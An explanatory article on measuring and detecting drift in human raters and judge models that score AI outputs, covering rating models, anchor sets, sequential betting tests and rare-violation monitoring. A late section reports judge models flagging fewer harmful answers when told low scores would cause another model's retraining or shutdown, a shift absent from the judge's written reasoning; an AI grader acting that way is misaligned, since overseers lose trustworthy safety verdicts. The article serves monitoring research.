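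In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, so there was no doubt about whether the command was safe. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

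Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall comes from comparing different people. Unless Anthropic randomly assigned when that command appeared, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked through fastest. The testers also had no real projects to protect, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic used the results to argue for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, but this doesn't change what the testers did.

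A tester could also both trust the agent and apply a laxer standard. After 50 harmless requests, a person has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and checking every command takes time. The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets, may also contribute. The trust is justified only if people become careful again when the agent starts to make mistakes. Anthropic could test this by showing some testers several minor errors before the dangerous command. If those testers caught the command more often than testers who had seen no errors, their approval would depend at least partly on the agent's record.

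The distinction would matter to a developer who used approvals as training labels. Requests made late in a long session would seem safer than identical requests made early, and a reward model that wasn't given each request's position in the session would learn a mixture of the early and late standards.

### What developers publish about individual raters

Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 contain the same short passage on crowd workers. It says the workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, and that Anthropic works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces. It doesn't include the number of workers, their agreement rates or how long they stay. The training data sections of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 Instant and August GPT-5.6 cards mention human trainers only as one source of data.

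The 2020 summarisation project published much more, including demographic details for 21 raters and their rates of agreement with researchers, which ranged from about 65% to 85% depending on the rater and the difficulty of the comparison. Stiennon and colleagues report that they kept good raters throughout the project and dismissed the worst performers. This probably raised average agreement over time even if no individual improved, so the average is weak evidence about drift in the raters who stayed. Separating the effect of dismissals from drift would require dated scores for each rater on repeated items.

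## Statistical models that separate a changed grader from changed work

A developer who has dated scores on repeated items can estimate the quality of the work and the severity of each grader together. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989 for human ratings. A facet is anything that systematically affects a score, such as the answer, the task or the grader. The model can correct for a change in severity fairly well if the graders' work overlaps enough, but it does less well when a grader's judgement changes in other ways. The AI studies described below used the model to compare graders rather than to track them over time.

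### The rating model term by term

The model describes the choice between two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k:

ln(chance of k / chance of k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity at time t − threshold k

Quality is a property of the answer and stays the same whoever grades it. Difficulty is a property of the task or criterion. For example, high marks for completeness may be harder to earn than high marks for politeness. Severity describes how harsh one grader is in one period. Each threshold describes how hard it is to move up one step on the scale, and moving from 3 to 4 is usually harder than moving from 1 to 2. All four terms are in logits, so the analyst can add and subtract them. When quality equals the sum of the other three, the two neighbouring scores are equally likely.

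A pass/fail grade has only one threshold. If an answer's quality exactly equals the difficulty plus the threshold, a grader with a severity of 0 passes it 50% of the time. If the grader's severity rises to 0.5, the log-odds of a pass fall to −0.5, and the chance of a pass falls to 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 38%.

On a longer scale, the same rise in severity multiplies the odds at every step by e^−0.5, or 0.61. The table shows the effect on a four-point scale with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1, for an answer whose quality is 0.5 logits above the task's difficulty.

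| Severity | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 25.8% | 42.6% | 25.8% | 2.88 |
| 0.5 | 13.4% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 2.50 |

How much a more severe grader lowers the pass rate depends on the answers. A rise of 0.5 logits in severity lowers a borderline answer's chance of passing by 12 percentage points, but lowers it by only 6 for an answer that used to pass 88% of the time. This matters for safety scores, which are often close to 100%. If every answer had a 99% chance of passing, the same rise would lower the pass rate only to 98.4%, but the number of reported failures would grow by almost two thirds.

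#### Testing whether a grader has moved

Suppose the estimates of a grader's severity are 0 in January and 0.5 in June, each with a standard error of 0.15. The standard error of the difference is √(0.15² + 0.15²), or about 0.21, so

z = 0.5 / 0.21 ≈ 2.4

A stable grader would show a difference this large less than 2% of the time. That is fairly good evidence that the grader changed if the developer already had reason to check that grader. The evidence is much weaker if the developer tests 20 graders and picks the one with the largest difference, because the chance of at least one such result among 20 stable graders is about 31%.

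The precision of an estimate of a grader's strictness depends heavily on which answers are graded. If the quality of the answers is already known, a standard error of 0.15 requires about 180 pass/fail grades on borderline answers. It requires about 4,500 on answers that pass 99% of the time, because a lenient grader and a fairly strict one would both pass nearly all of them. Developers monitoring safety graders therefore need plenty of borderline answers.

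### Linking graders and periods

Severity estimates are comparable only if shared work connects the graders. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) suggests collecting three to five ratings of each output, but warns that repeated ratings alone are not enough. If raters A and B grade one set of answers and C and D grade another, every answer has two grades, but if A gives lower grades than C, nobody can tell whether A is harsher or graded worse answers.

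If B shares some answers with A and others with C, the analyst can compare A with C indirectly, through B. Periods can be linked the same way, but errors build up along the chain. Suppose a developer compares each month only with the previous one, and each comparison has an independent standard error of 0.15 logits. After twelve comparisons, the standard error of the total change is 0.15 × √12, or about 0.52 logits, which is as large as the drift in the worked example. Having graders rescore some of January's answers every month avoids this build-up.

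Using the same graders doesn't put two periods on the same scale if the graders all drift together. The model needs a zero point, which analysts often set at the graders' average severity. If the analyst does this separately in each period and every grader becomes 0.5 logits harsher, the estimated severities will not change, and the later answers will seem 0.5 logits worse than they are. To measure the drift, the analyst needs answers that graders scored in both periods, and must hold the quality of those answers constant in the model while letting average severity change.

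A judge model with downloadable weights could provide another link between the two months if the developer keeps its weights, prompt and serving software fixed. The judge would score all the answers from both months, and its severity should stay the same. This works only if the judge is equally severe on old and new kinds of answers, which may not be true once a policy has trained against a similar judge.

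### Other ways to model drift

The analyst must also decide how freely the model lets severity change. One option is to add a single term for each period, which shows the average change but hides individual graders' changes in opposite directions. Another is to estimate each grader's severity separately in each period. Park describes how Congdon and McQueen did this for each day of a marking session. This approach allows any pattern of change, but each estimate is noisy because it uses only one day's grades.

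Bayesian models can reduce this noise by linking adjacent periods. They assume that a grader's severity in one period follows a normal distribution centred on their severity in the period before, with a standard deviation σ that is larger for more erratic graders. In the worked example, the raw estimate of the drift was 0.5 logits. If σ is 0.2, the model shrinks this to 0.24, because a change of 0.5 would be unusual for such a stable grader. If σ is 1, the estimate only shrinks to 0.48. The choice of σ affects the estimate less when each period contains more grades.

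The assumption of small steps suits human graders better than judge models. A provider can replace a judge model overnight, and a statistical model built for small steps would fit part of the jump as noise or spread it over several periods. If the developer knows the date of the change, treating the new version as a new grader with its own severity works better.

Generalizability theory, which Harik and colleagues applied to medical licensing ratings, divides the variation in scores into shares due to candidates, tasks, raters, occasions and their combinations. If raters differ a lot but each stays steady, assigning more raters to each answer would help. If a large share comes from raters changing between months, more frequent checks would help more. These shares describe the whole group, so they don't identify which rater changed.

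A marginal homogeneity test doesn't require an estimate of quality. Raters score old papers a second time, and the analyst checks whether the overall distribution of scores has changed. Sgammato and Donoghue (2018), in *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift*, studied this test by simulation. For pass/fail grades it comes down to comparing the two kinds of reversal. Suppose that out of 200 papers, 30 go from pass to fail and 12 go from fail to pass. Then

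z = (30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) ≈ 2.8

which is good evidence that the raters became stricter. If 21 papers had changed in each direction, z would be zero. The raters would have repeated their original verdict on 79% of papers in both cases, so the rate of agreement alone can't reveal the drift. But the test has a blind spot of its own. Raters who become careless may reverse as many passes as fails, and the test would then find nothing.

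### Park's simulations and the cost of lost discrimination

Park's signal-detection model can represent such carelessness because it estimates discrimination as well as severity. Discrimination, d, is the distance between the average perceived quality of neighbouring classes of essays, and the rater's cut-offs lie between those averages. Park simulated ten raters scoring 1,080 essays on a six-point scale, with two raters per essay, compared two scoring occasions, and ran each condition 100 times. The table shows the expected share of essays that the model classified correctly in the design where all raters scored the same number of essays.

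| Change on the second occasion | First occasion | Second occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Six raters become more lenient | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| Six raters become stricter | 84.3% | 82.5% |
| Some become stricter and others more lenient | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| All raters discriminate better | 61.9% | 84.3% |

An uneven design, in which some raters scored far more essays than others, gave similar results. Park raised discrimination, but the last row can also be read in reverse. If raters' discrimination fell from the higher level to the lower one, accuracy would drop from about 84% to 62%.

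However, the changes were not comparable in size. Average discrimination doubled from 2 to 4, while the cut-offs moved by only 1, a quarter of the average distance between classes. A larger shift in severity might have done more harm.

Without the model's adjustment for the new cut-offs, the scores would also have lost more accuracy. In Park's model, a typical rater with d = 4 scores an essay from a middle quality class too low 12% of the time, and 27% of the time after the cut-offs rise by 1. The simulations therefore support correcting for severity.

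#### When two models disagree about the same raters

Different rating models can also disagree about whether raters have changed. Park analysed a year of scores from a high-school writing test with the signal-detection model and with two models from item response theory, the broader family that includes the Rasch model. By the signal-detection model's estimates, the raters improved greatly, with average discrimination rising from 5.8 in January to 8.9 in December. The graded response model, one of the two item response models, gave 3.8 in January and 3.4 in December, with no clear trend over the year. The two scales differ, so only the trends are comparable.

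The distribution of the essays may explain the conflict. Most belonged to the middle two of the four classes, and fewer than 3% belonged to the lowest in any month. Item response models often assume that quality follows a normal distribution, and Park's simulations showed that they underestimate discrimination when quality doesn't. Safety tests can produce even more lopsided results, with nearly all answers acceptable. A developer who fits only one model to such scores could mistake a property of the model for a change in the graders. Trusted reference grades would help decide which trend is right.

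### Correcting human labels of AI outputs

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet model to 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. Fifteen raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, using a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including human writers, a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences, and models trained in different ways.

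In the model's estimates, three raters were consistently lenient, three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also strongly preferred the middle of the scale. Agreement was modest, with weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50, partly because most raters gave so many 7s.

Adjusting the scores changed the ranking of the AI systems. In the raw averages, a model trained on human-written news summaries ranked just above one trained on human feedback, but after adjustment the feedback model ranked higher. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that the raters whose scores determined the feedback model's result were severe and avoided the ends of the scale. They warn that developers who rely on raw averages may choose a worse system.

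The ranking is weaker evidence for severity correction than it appears. The feedback model had already overtaken its rival in a simpler statistical model with no rater terms, so correcting for severity can't explain that swap. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater who was equally harsh on everything would have lowered all 19 systems' scores about equally and changed their order little.

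The changes probably came from raters who were harsher on some systems than others, or from the way Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model. They fitted it separately to each system because they could not estimate a joint model with a term for the system. Each fit has its own zero point, so a quality of 1 logit may not mean the same thing for two systems. They present the results as a proof of concept. Their model also has no term for time, so it would average a rater's early and late standards.

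### Placing judge models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the same kind of model to compare judge models with people. They started with 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated using ten questions about hatefulness, ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from the human ratings. They then had nine judge models rate 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings, and estimated only the judges' severity and use of the response scale.

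A high score means a hateful comment, so a judge with lower severity flags comments more readily. All nine judges had lower severity than the median human rater, ranging from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of any two neighbouring answers on the scale were about three times GPT-5.4's.

These severities depended on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four judges became significantly less likely to flag comments. GPT-OSS 120B shifted by about 0.6 logits, more than the drift in the worked example. Asking the questions one at a time lowered MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03. A developer who made either change while replacing the judge could not tell how much of the shift came from the new judge.

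A single severity figure also hid large differences between kinds of comment. Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether each judge was more or less severe than usual when a comment targeted a particular group, such as women or Muslims. They found a significant difference in 82 of the 126 combinations of judge and group. All nine judges flagged comments targeting Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted. If such comments became more common on a platform, a judge's average severity would seem to fall even though the judge had not changed.

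The model also revealed a problem that did not show up in the agreement figures. The judges agreed well on whether a comment called for violence, but they did not use the five possible answers as an ordered scale. A developer who found this would have reason to merge some of the answers before looking for drift.

Sachdeva and Boudol included no term for time and collected one rating per comment from each judge, so their results describe severity rather than drift. But a developer could easily use their design to test a version change by placing each new version on the same human scale and comparing the severities, as long as the prompt and the comments stayed the same.

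### A model that includes the order of grading

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add two effects that depend on the order in which a rater works. The rater's severity towards one subject can depend on the quality of the subject just before it. Discrimination can also change smoothly over the sequence, as it would if raters learned or grew tired. A simplified version for AI answers is

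log-odds of the higher score = discrimination at this position × (quality − severity − c × quality of previous answer − threshold)

If c is positive, a good answer makes the rater harsher on the next one, which is the contrast effect. With c = 0.2, an answer 2 logits above average would make the rater 0.4 logits harsher on the next answer. If c is negative, the rater's scores move towards the quality of the previous answer.

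The model separates these effects from a loss of discrimination, but it holds a rater's average severity on each criterion constant. It therefore complements the models that link severity across periods. Mignemi and colleagues tested it in simulations and applied it to ratings of smells and of health-care professionals. Neither application involves AI outputs, so it is unknown how much the model would help with AI labels.

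Labelling software can record the order of a person's work, so human preference and safety ratings are a natural place to try the model. For a judge model that scores each answer in a separate call, c should be zero because the judge has no access to the previous answer. The effect could return if a developer puts several answers in one prompt to save money.

### How well the models transfer to judge models

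Linking is much easier with judge models than with people. Until the provider withdraws the old version, a developer can have both the old and new versions score every item as many times as needed. Scoring 1,000 answers three times with each version would cost about $25 at the average price per call in Sunkavalli's audit. When both versions have scored every answer, the difference between their average scores is a good estimate of the change in severity. The rating model is more useful when different graders score different answers, as is usual with human raters.

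#### Errors that graders share

The standard model assumes that the errors left after accounting for quality, severity and the other terms are independent. Repeated calls to a judge break this assumption. Suppose a developer has each version of a judge grade 18 borderline answers ten times, for 180 grades per version. If repeated verdicts on the same answer correlate at 0.9, the 180 grades carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the true standard error is about 0.45 instead of 0.15. If the two versions also make unrelated errors, z for a drift of 0.5 logits falls from 2.4 to 0.8. Judging 180 different answers once each would give a much more reliable test with the same number of calls.

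Errors that judges share are harder to detect because they can end up in the model's estimates of quality. If every judge in a panel overrates confident answers, the model's quality estimates for those answers will be too high, with small standard errors. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this problem in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They fitted one Rasch model to scores from eight human raters and another to scores from 17 judge models, all for the same 1,600 news summaries.

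By the usual reliability statistic, the judge models' quality estimates were more precise than the humans' (0.95 against 0.86, where 1 would mean no measurement error), partly because there were more judges than human raters. But the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37, so a precise estimate from judge models can still differ greatly from the human one. Agreement was higher, at 0.69, when Cong and colleagues compared the three expert raters with the seven largest judges, so noise from crowd workers and small models accounts for part of the gap.

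The cases that were hard for human raters also differed from those that were hard for judge models. Cong and colleagues measured how far individual scores were from the model's predictions, and called a case hard if the typical distance was above the median for that group. On factual consistency with the source article, 75% of cases were hard for the judge models and 51% for the humans. On coherence, 35% were hard for the judge models and 57% for the humans. A developer who selects check items because human raters disagree about them may therefore miss the cases where judge models are least predictable.

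The model from Mignemi and colleagues includes a term for error that all raters share on one criterion for one subject, so adding more raters does not make the quality estimate look ever more precise. This is only a partial remedy, because if the judges overrate an answer on every criterion, the model can't distinguish that error from real quality without an outside reference.

#### Severity that depends on the work

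Subtracting a single severity figure works only if the grader is equally harsh on all answers. The new Gemma version's scores shifted in opposite directions on weak and strong proposals, and the shifts nearly cancelled out, so a Rasch model with one severity per version would show almost no drift. The analyst can let discrimination differ between versions or add a separate severity for each kind of answer. These additions need more data and correct only for differences the analyst included.

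Severity estimates also depend on the scoring protocol. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) reports more than 10,000 ratings from each of four judge models under each of two protocols. Switching protocols moved the judges' average scores by 22 to 46 points out of 100, and the shifts differed enough between judges that severity rankings from one protocol did not reliably hold under the other. A severity estimate from one protocol therefore can't be used to correct scores from another.

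The standard methods for fitting these models may need checking. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which researchers developed those methods. An examination board may have thousands of candidates and dozens of raters, while a developer may have thousands of prompts but only two versions of a judge. Developers can test a method by simulating data with the same number of prompts and judge versions and a known amount of drift, then checking whether the method recovers that amount.

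#### Treating the judge as the test taker

A developer can also test the judge itself and look for unusual patterns in its answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a statistical model fitted to 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 safety questions and used to detect unannounced changes to a language model. This check looks at which questions a model answers differently, so it can reveal a change that leaves the average score the same. Applied to a judge, it could give early warning of a new version, but the developer would still need to have the judge score a fixed set of answers to learn whether it had become harsher.

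#### Preference labels

Since a constant change in severity cancels out in preference labels, an analyst would instead model changes in the weight that raters give to a feature such as caution, with an extra term in the Bradley–Terry curve:

log-odds of preferring A = r_A − r_B + Δw at time t × (caution_A − caution_B)

If the policy's answers become more cautious while raters start to value caution more, the analyst still needs ratings of some of the same pairs in both periods to separate the two changes. The analyst must also choose which features to measure, and a change in the weight raters give to any unmeasured feature would remain in the rewards.

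## Detecting drift by re-scoring fixed items

Exam boards already check their examiners against anchor sets. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) analysed about 11.8 million such checks from four boards that mark school exams on screen.

### Building an anchor set

The boards call their anchors seeds. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some pupils' answers and agree on a mark for each. The marking software then mixes these answers into examiners' ordinary work at unpredictable times, typically as about 5% of what they mark, and hides the agreed mark. For each seed, the board calculates

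difference = examiner's mark − agreed mark

A positive difference means the examiner was too lenient. In 2015, examiners gave exactly the agreed mark on 94.7% of 2.2 million physics seeds. They were too severe on 59,683 and too lenient on 56,758, so as a group they showed almost no bias. The same records also show how accurately each examiner marks. *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, says a board may stop an examiner whose mark on a seed is far from the agreed one, retrain them and check their earlier marking.

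A developer can build an anchor set for AI outputs in the same way, starting with answers from the whole range of quality. For questions about paracetamol, the set might include answers with the correct dose limit and a clear warning, answers with a dangerous dose, and many borderline ones. The developer learns little from answers that every grader scores the same way. Rhead and colleagues note that examiners may agree perfectly on a seed because the pupil left the answer blank. They also warn that a board could make its marking look better by removing the seeds that examiners often get wrong, which would weaken the check.

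Next, trusted graders score each answer independently, settle their disagreements, and record a reference grade and the rubric they used. The developer then mixes these anchor answers into live work and has graders score them again at regular intervals and after any change of judge version, prompt or labelling vendor. If most graders later give an anchor a different score, the reference grade itself may be wrong.

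The last step is to compare the scores in pairs. For each of the m anchors, the developer subtracts the old score from the new one, then calculates

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √m)

Pairing removes the variation in quality between answers, which would otherwise hide a small shift. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American pupils, uses the paired t statistic when raters rescore answers from earlier years. Under the rule in NAEP's *t statistics*, raters stop scoring if t falls outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5. Consistent raters fail about 15% of these checks. That rate is acceptable if an alarm only leads to a short discussion, but a developer who might withdraw a product because of an alarm needs a wider range.

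#### Anchors chosen by their old scores

Low scores are often rare, so a developer may want to include equal numbers of anchors from each score level. This can make a steady grader appear to drift. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, and a grader gives the right verdict on 90% of both good and bad answers, with independent errors each time it grades. The grader fails 180 answers, half of them acceptable. If the developer picks 100 failed and 100 passed answers as anchors, the same grader will next time fail about 50 of the first group and 11 of the second. Failures drop from 100 to about 61, and a paired test would give very strong evidence that the grader had become more lenient.

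Donoghue and Sgammato found in a large simulation that the paired t-test gave far too many false alarms when the anchor answers included equal numbers from each score level. It kept to its intended false-alarm rate only when the anchor answers matched the original distribution of scores. The marginal homogeneity test had the same problem. NAEP mixes these two ways of choosing anchor answers, so its rule may stop raters more often than the stated 15%.

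Their solution is to use a second set of scores from the first occasion. For all the answers that originally got a 2, for example, the analyst compares the second scores with the new ones, then does the same at every other level and combines the results. In the simulation, this kept false alarms at about 2% or below on average, whichever way the anchors were chosen. With a judge model, the developer can get the second set by running the old version again after choosing the anchors. Choosing the anchors by human grades instead of the judge's own scores also avoids the problem.

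### How many anchors a version change needs

Sunkavalli used his essay data to test how small an anchor set could be. For each of the five version changes, he repeatedly sampled essays, averaged three scores from each version, and ran a paired t-test at the 5% level. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The test needed about 100 essays to detect the smallest change, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, 99% of the time. When he compared scores from the same version, the test gave a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time.

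The difference between two versions' scores on an essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. Even at 47 points, the standard error of the mean difference is 10.5 points with 20 anchor essays, so a 19-point shift is only 1.8 standard errors. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points and the same shift is 4.0 standard errors. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of anchors, so detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many. A developer should therefore decide how large a shift would matter before choosing the number of anchors.

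At the audit's average price, the 20-essay check would cost about 50 cents. The sample sizes may not apply to other tasks, because they depend on how much the two versions' scores differ on individual items.

#### Checking severity rather than agreement

Many teams monitor a judge's agreement with human grades instead of its severity. Sunkavalli also tested this approach, using weighted kappa to measure agreement. With 20 essays, the agreement check caught the largest change, a 133-point shift between two versions of Claude Sonnet, 77% of the time. The severity check caught a 45-point change more often than that.

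Human grades cancel out of the severity check, but their noise affects the agreement figures. Agreement can also stay level while severity changes, because a judge that goes from 60 points too lenient to 60 points too strict is still just as far from the human standard. When agreement does fall, the developer can't tell from that alone whether the judge became harsher or more lenient, or by how much, and needs both facts to correct the scores.

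A severity check can miss opposite shifts on weak and strong work, like those of the new Gemma version. To catch these, the developer has to compare old and new scores separately for weak and strong anchors, with enough anchors in each group.

### A test that can run continuously

A paired test at the 5% level suits a single comparison, such as comparing scores from before and after a known version change. If a developer repeats the test every week on fresh scores and the judge never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 64%. Providers can change a model without notice, so developers need a test they can check as often as they like.

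Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe a way to do this that treats evidence as winnings from a fair game. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and call the fall in the judge's score on an anchor, relative to its baseline, the gap. The developer starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. After each anchor,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × gap)

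where λ is the size of the bet, which the developer must choose before getting the score. If the judge hasn't changed, the gaps average zero and the bets neither gain nor lose on average. The chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the developer looks. This result is Ville's inequality, and it allows the developer to raise an alarm at 20 with a false-alarm risk of no more than 5% over the whole period.

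With λ = 0.5 and a steady gap of 0.2, each anchor multiplies wealth by 1.1. Wealth is 2.6 after 10 anchors and 6.7 after 20, and it passes the alarm threshold of 20 at the 32nd. A steady gap of 0.05 would take 122 anchors. Noise slows the test. If the gap alternates between 0.6 and −0.2, which also averages 0.2, the alarm comes at the 37th anchor.

Wealth can also shrink while the judge is stable. If the gap alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, every pair of anchors multiplies wealth by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 500 such anchors, wealth has fallen to 0.08, and a steady gap of 0.2 would then need 58 anchors to trigger the alarm instead of 32. Setting each bet from the past gaps reduces this loss, because the bets become small when those gaps show no sign of drift.

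### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

Li runs two betting tests at once to find out why a chatbot's scores have fallen. The live test checks whether the quality of current answers has dropped. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a stronger judge scores a sample of them. The anchor test checks whether the stronger judge's scoring has changed relative to human grades. After every fifth live answer, the stronger judge rescores one of 200 fixed answers, and the test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human grades for those answers.

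A worse chatbot can't affect the anchor test, because the anchor answers and their human grades are saved and only the judge's scores can change. The human grades only reduce noise. They don't have to be right, because they are also part of the baseline gap and cancel out of the average change.

If the strong judge becomes harsher, however, both tests can raise alarms, because it also scores the live answers. Li therefore uses a guard window. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the live test, or within a set number of live answers after it, Li concludes that the judge changed. Otherwise, Li attributes the live test's alarm to the product. Suppose the judge has become harsher, and the live test raises an alarm at answer 700 and the anchor test at answer 900. With a window of 300 answers, Li would correctly attribute the alarm to the judge, but with a window of 150, Li would attribute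 it to the product.

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300. The answers came from HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot responses with human ratings, and from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the anchor test detected this change.

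| Number of anchors | How often the judge rescored one | HelpSteer2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 answers | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | Every 8 answers | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | Every 5 answers | 100% | 83% |

With the largest set, Li's method attributed the drift to the judge in all 60 HelpSteer2 runs, typically about 500 answers after the change. All 60 runs repeat the same version change, so they show that the test is reliable for a shift of that size, but not that it would catch 60 different changes. The method was also unlikely to attribute the drift to the product, because the live test checks only for falls in quality and the new judge was more lenient.

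In a harder test, Li gave the original judge a stricter prompt, telling it to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered scores enough to set off the live test as well. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs with a guard window of 300 answers, and in 91 with a window of 50. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores further, it did so in all 120 runs.

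In half of those runs the chatbot had also become worse, and Li counts attributing the alarm to the judge as correct there too. A team that gets this result therefore can't assume that the chatbot hasn't become worse, and should have people or the old judge grade recent answers before dismissing the alarm.

The anchor test must also detect a change in the judge before the live test does. In another experiment, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by about 0.25. With 50 anchors, one after every 20 answers, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors, one after every five answers, it never made this error.

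Li compared the betting-based anchor test with what the paper calls standard industry practice, a z-test on a rolling window of recent scores, repeated after every new score. On HelpSteer2, the rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams with no drift, compared with 3% for the anchor test. In 16 of 60 runs with a real change, the rolling test raised the alarm before the change happened. A more careful conventional method, with its threshold set on 60 drift-free streams, raised false alarms in 8% of runs but caught the Gemini version change in only 8%.

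Li's full arrangement costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every live answer, and the anchors account for less than a third of that. A developer who knows when the version changed can instead run a single paired comparison for far less.

### Rare violations

Safety graders are harder to monitor because the errors that matter most involve rare outputs. Suppose one output in 1,000 is a violation, and a grader catches 95% of violations while a new version catches 90%. The number of missed violations doubles from 5 to 10 per 100,000 outputs, but the recorded rate falls only from 95 to 90 per 100,000, which would hardly show on a dashboard.

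For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting this fall, the number of known violations needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430

This assumes separate samples for the two versions. To find 430 violations in live traffic, trusted reviewers would have to check about 430,000 outputs per version. Checking only the outputs the grader flagged would be much quicker, but it would reveal false alarms and none of the missed violations.

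A saved set of known violations avoids most of this work, and giving both versions the same set can reduce the number of violations needed. If only the old version catches 6% of the set and only the new version catches another 1%, about 220 violations are enough. Using the same set doesn't reduce the number needed if the two versions' errors are unrelated.

The result depends on which violations the developer saves. In *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), three judge models graded answers to requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The judges flagged 74% to 96% of blatantly harmful answers but only 33% to 39% of subtly harmful ones. A developer who saves only blatant cases could therefore see a high catch rate and still miss a change in how the judge treats subtle ones. The mix of blatant and subtle cases should also stay the same between checks, since adding blatant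 cases would raise the catch rate even if the judge hadn't changed.

Collecting enough verdicts is harder with human raters. Suppose a rater grades 200 outputs a day, and five of them are known violations. Detecting a five-point fall in that rater's accuracy would take 430 verdicts, or 86 working days, which is too long. Detecting a fall from 95% to 70% would take only about 32 verdicts, or seven days. The developer can therefore detect a sharp decline in one rater but has to pool verdicts from several raters to detect a small one.

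Adding known violations also makes violations much more common in the rater's work. With five known violations a day and one live violation per 1,000 outputs, about 96% of the violations the rater sees are tests. People tend to miss rare targets, so the added violations may keep the rater more alert. If they do, the measured catch rate would not apply to raters whose work contains no added violations.

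### When anchors stop representing live work

Re-scoring works only if graders treat anchors the same way they treat other items. Gupta and colleagues tested how much judges' verdicts depend on the surrounding prompt by having them grade 1,520 fixed answers, first with a neutral prompt and then with one added sentence about the consequences for the model being evaluated. In that sentence, they told the judges either that low scores would lead to retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

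The judges mostly became more lenient. In the largest shift, the share of subtly harmful HarmBench answers that DeepSeek-R1 flagged fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release. Some of this may be noise, because DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the share covers only 150 answers. But the other two judges ran at temperature zero, and their rates on the same answers fell by 4 to 7 points. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading it would probably not have revealed the shift.

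The experiment shows that a small difference in the prompt can change judges' verdicts, though it doesn't show that judges recognise anchors. If live requests mention deployment and anchor requests don't, the anchors will measure the judge's severity under conditions that differ from live work. Developers should therefore send anchors through the same software as live work, with the same prompt and at the same times.

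Human raters can also remember anchors. Rhead and colleagues point out that examiners who are told the agreed mark on a seed may reuse it if the seed comes back, and that some examiners may later mark seeds whose agreed marks they helped set. Both situations make marking look more consistent than it is. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a similar problem among online workers, who notice and flag test questions that repeat too often.

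The same paper cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 400 labels this gives 20 questions, the same as the exam boards' 5%, but for 10,000 labels it gives 100 instead of 500. The rule is meant for estimating a worker's overall accuracy, so it probably gives too few questions to track changes over time. A rater who gets ten anchors a day from a pool of 200 will have seen them all after 20 working days. Developers can enlarge the pool and give feedback only on items they won't use again.

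A judge model doesn't normally retain anything from earlier calls, but a new version may have been trained on published anchors. To test for this, Sunkavalli gave the judges the first 150 words of essays from his two public collections and checked whether they could reproduce the rest. He found no sign of memorised text, though he considers the test weak. Keeping anchors private reduces the risk.

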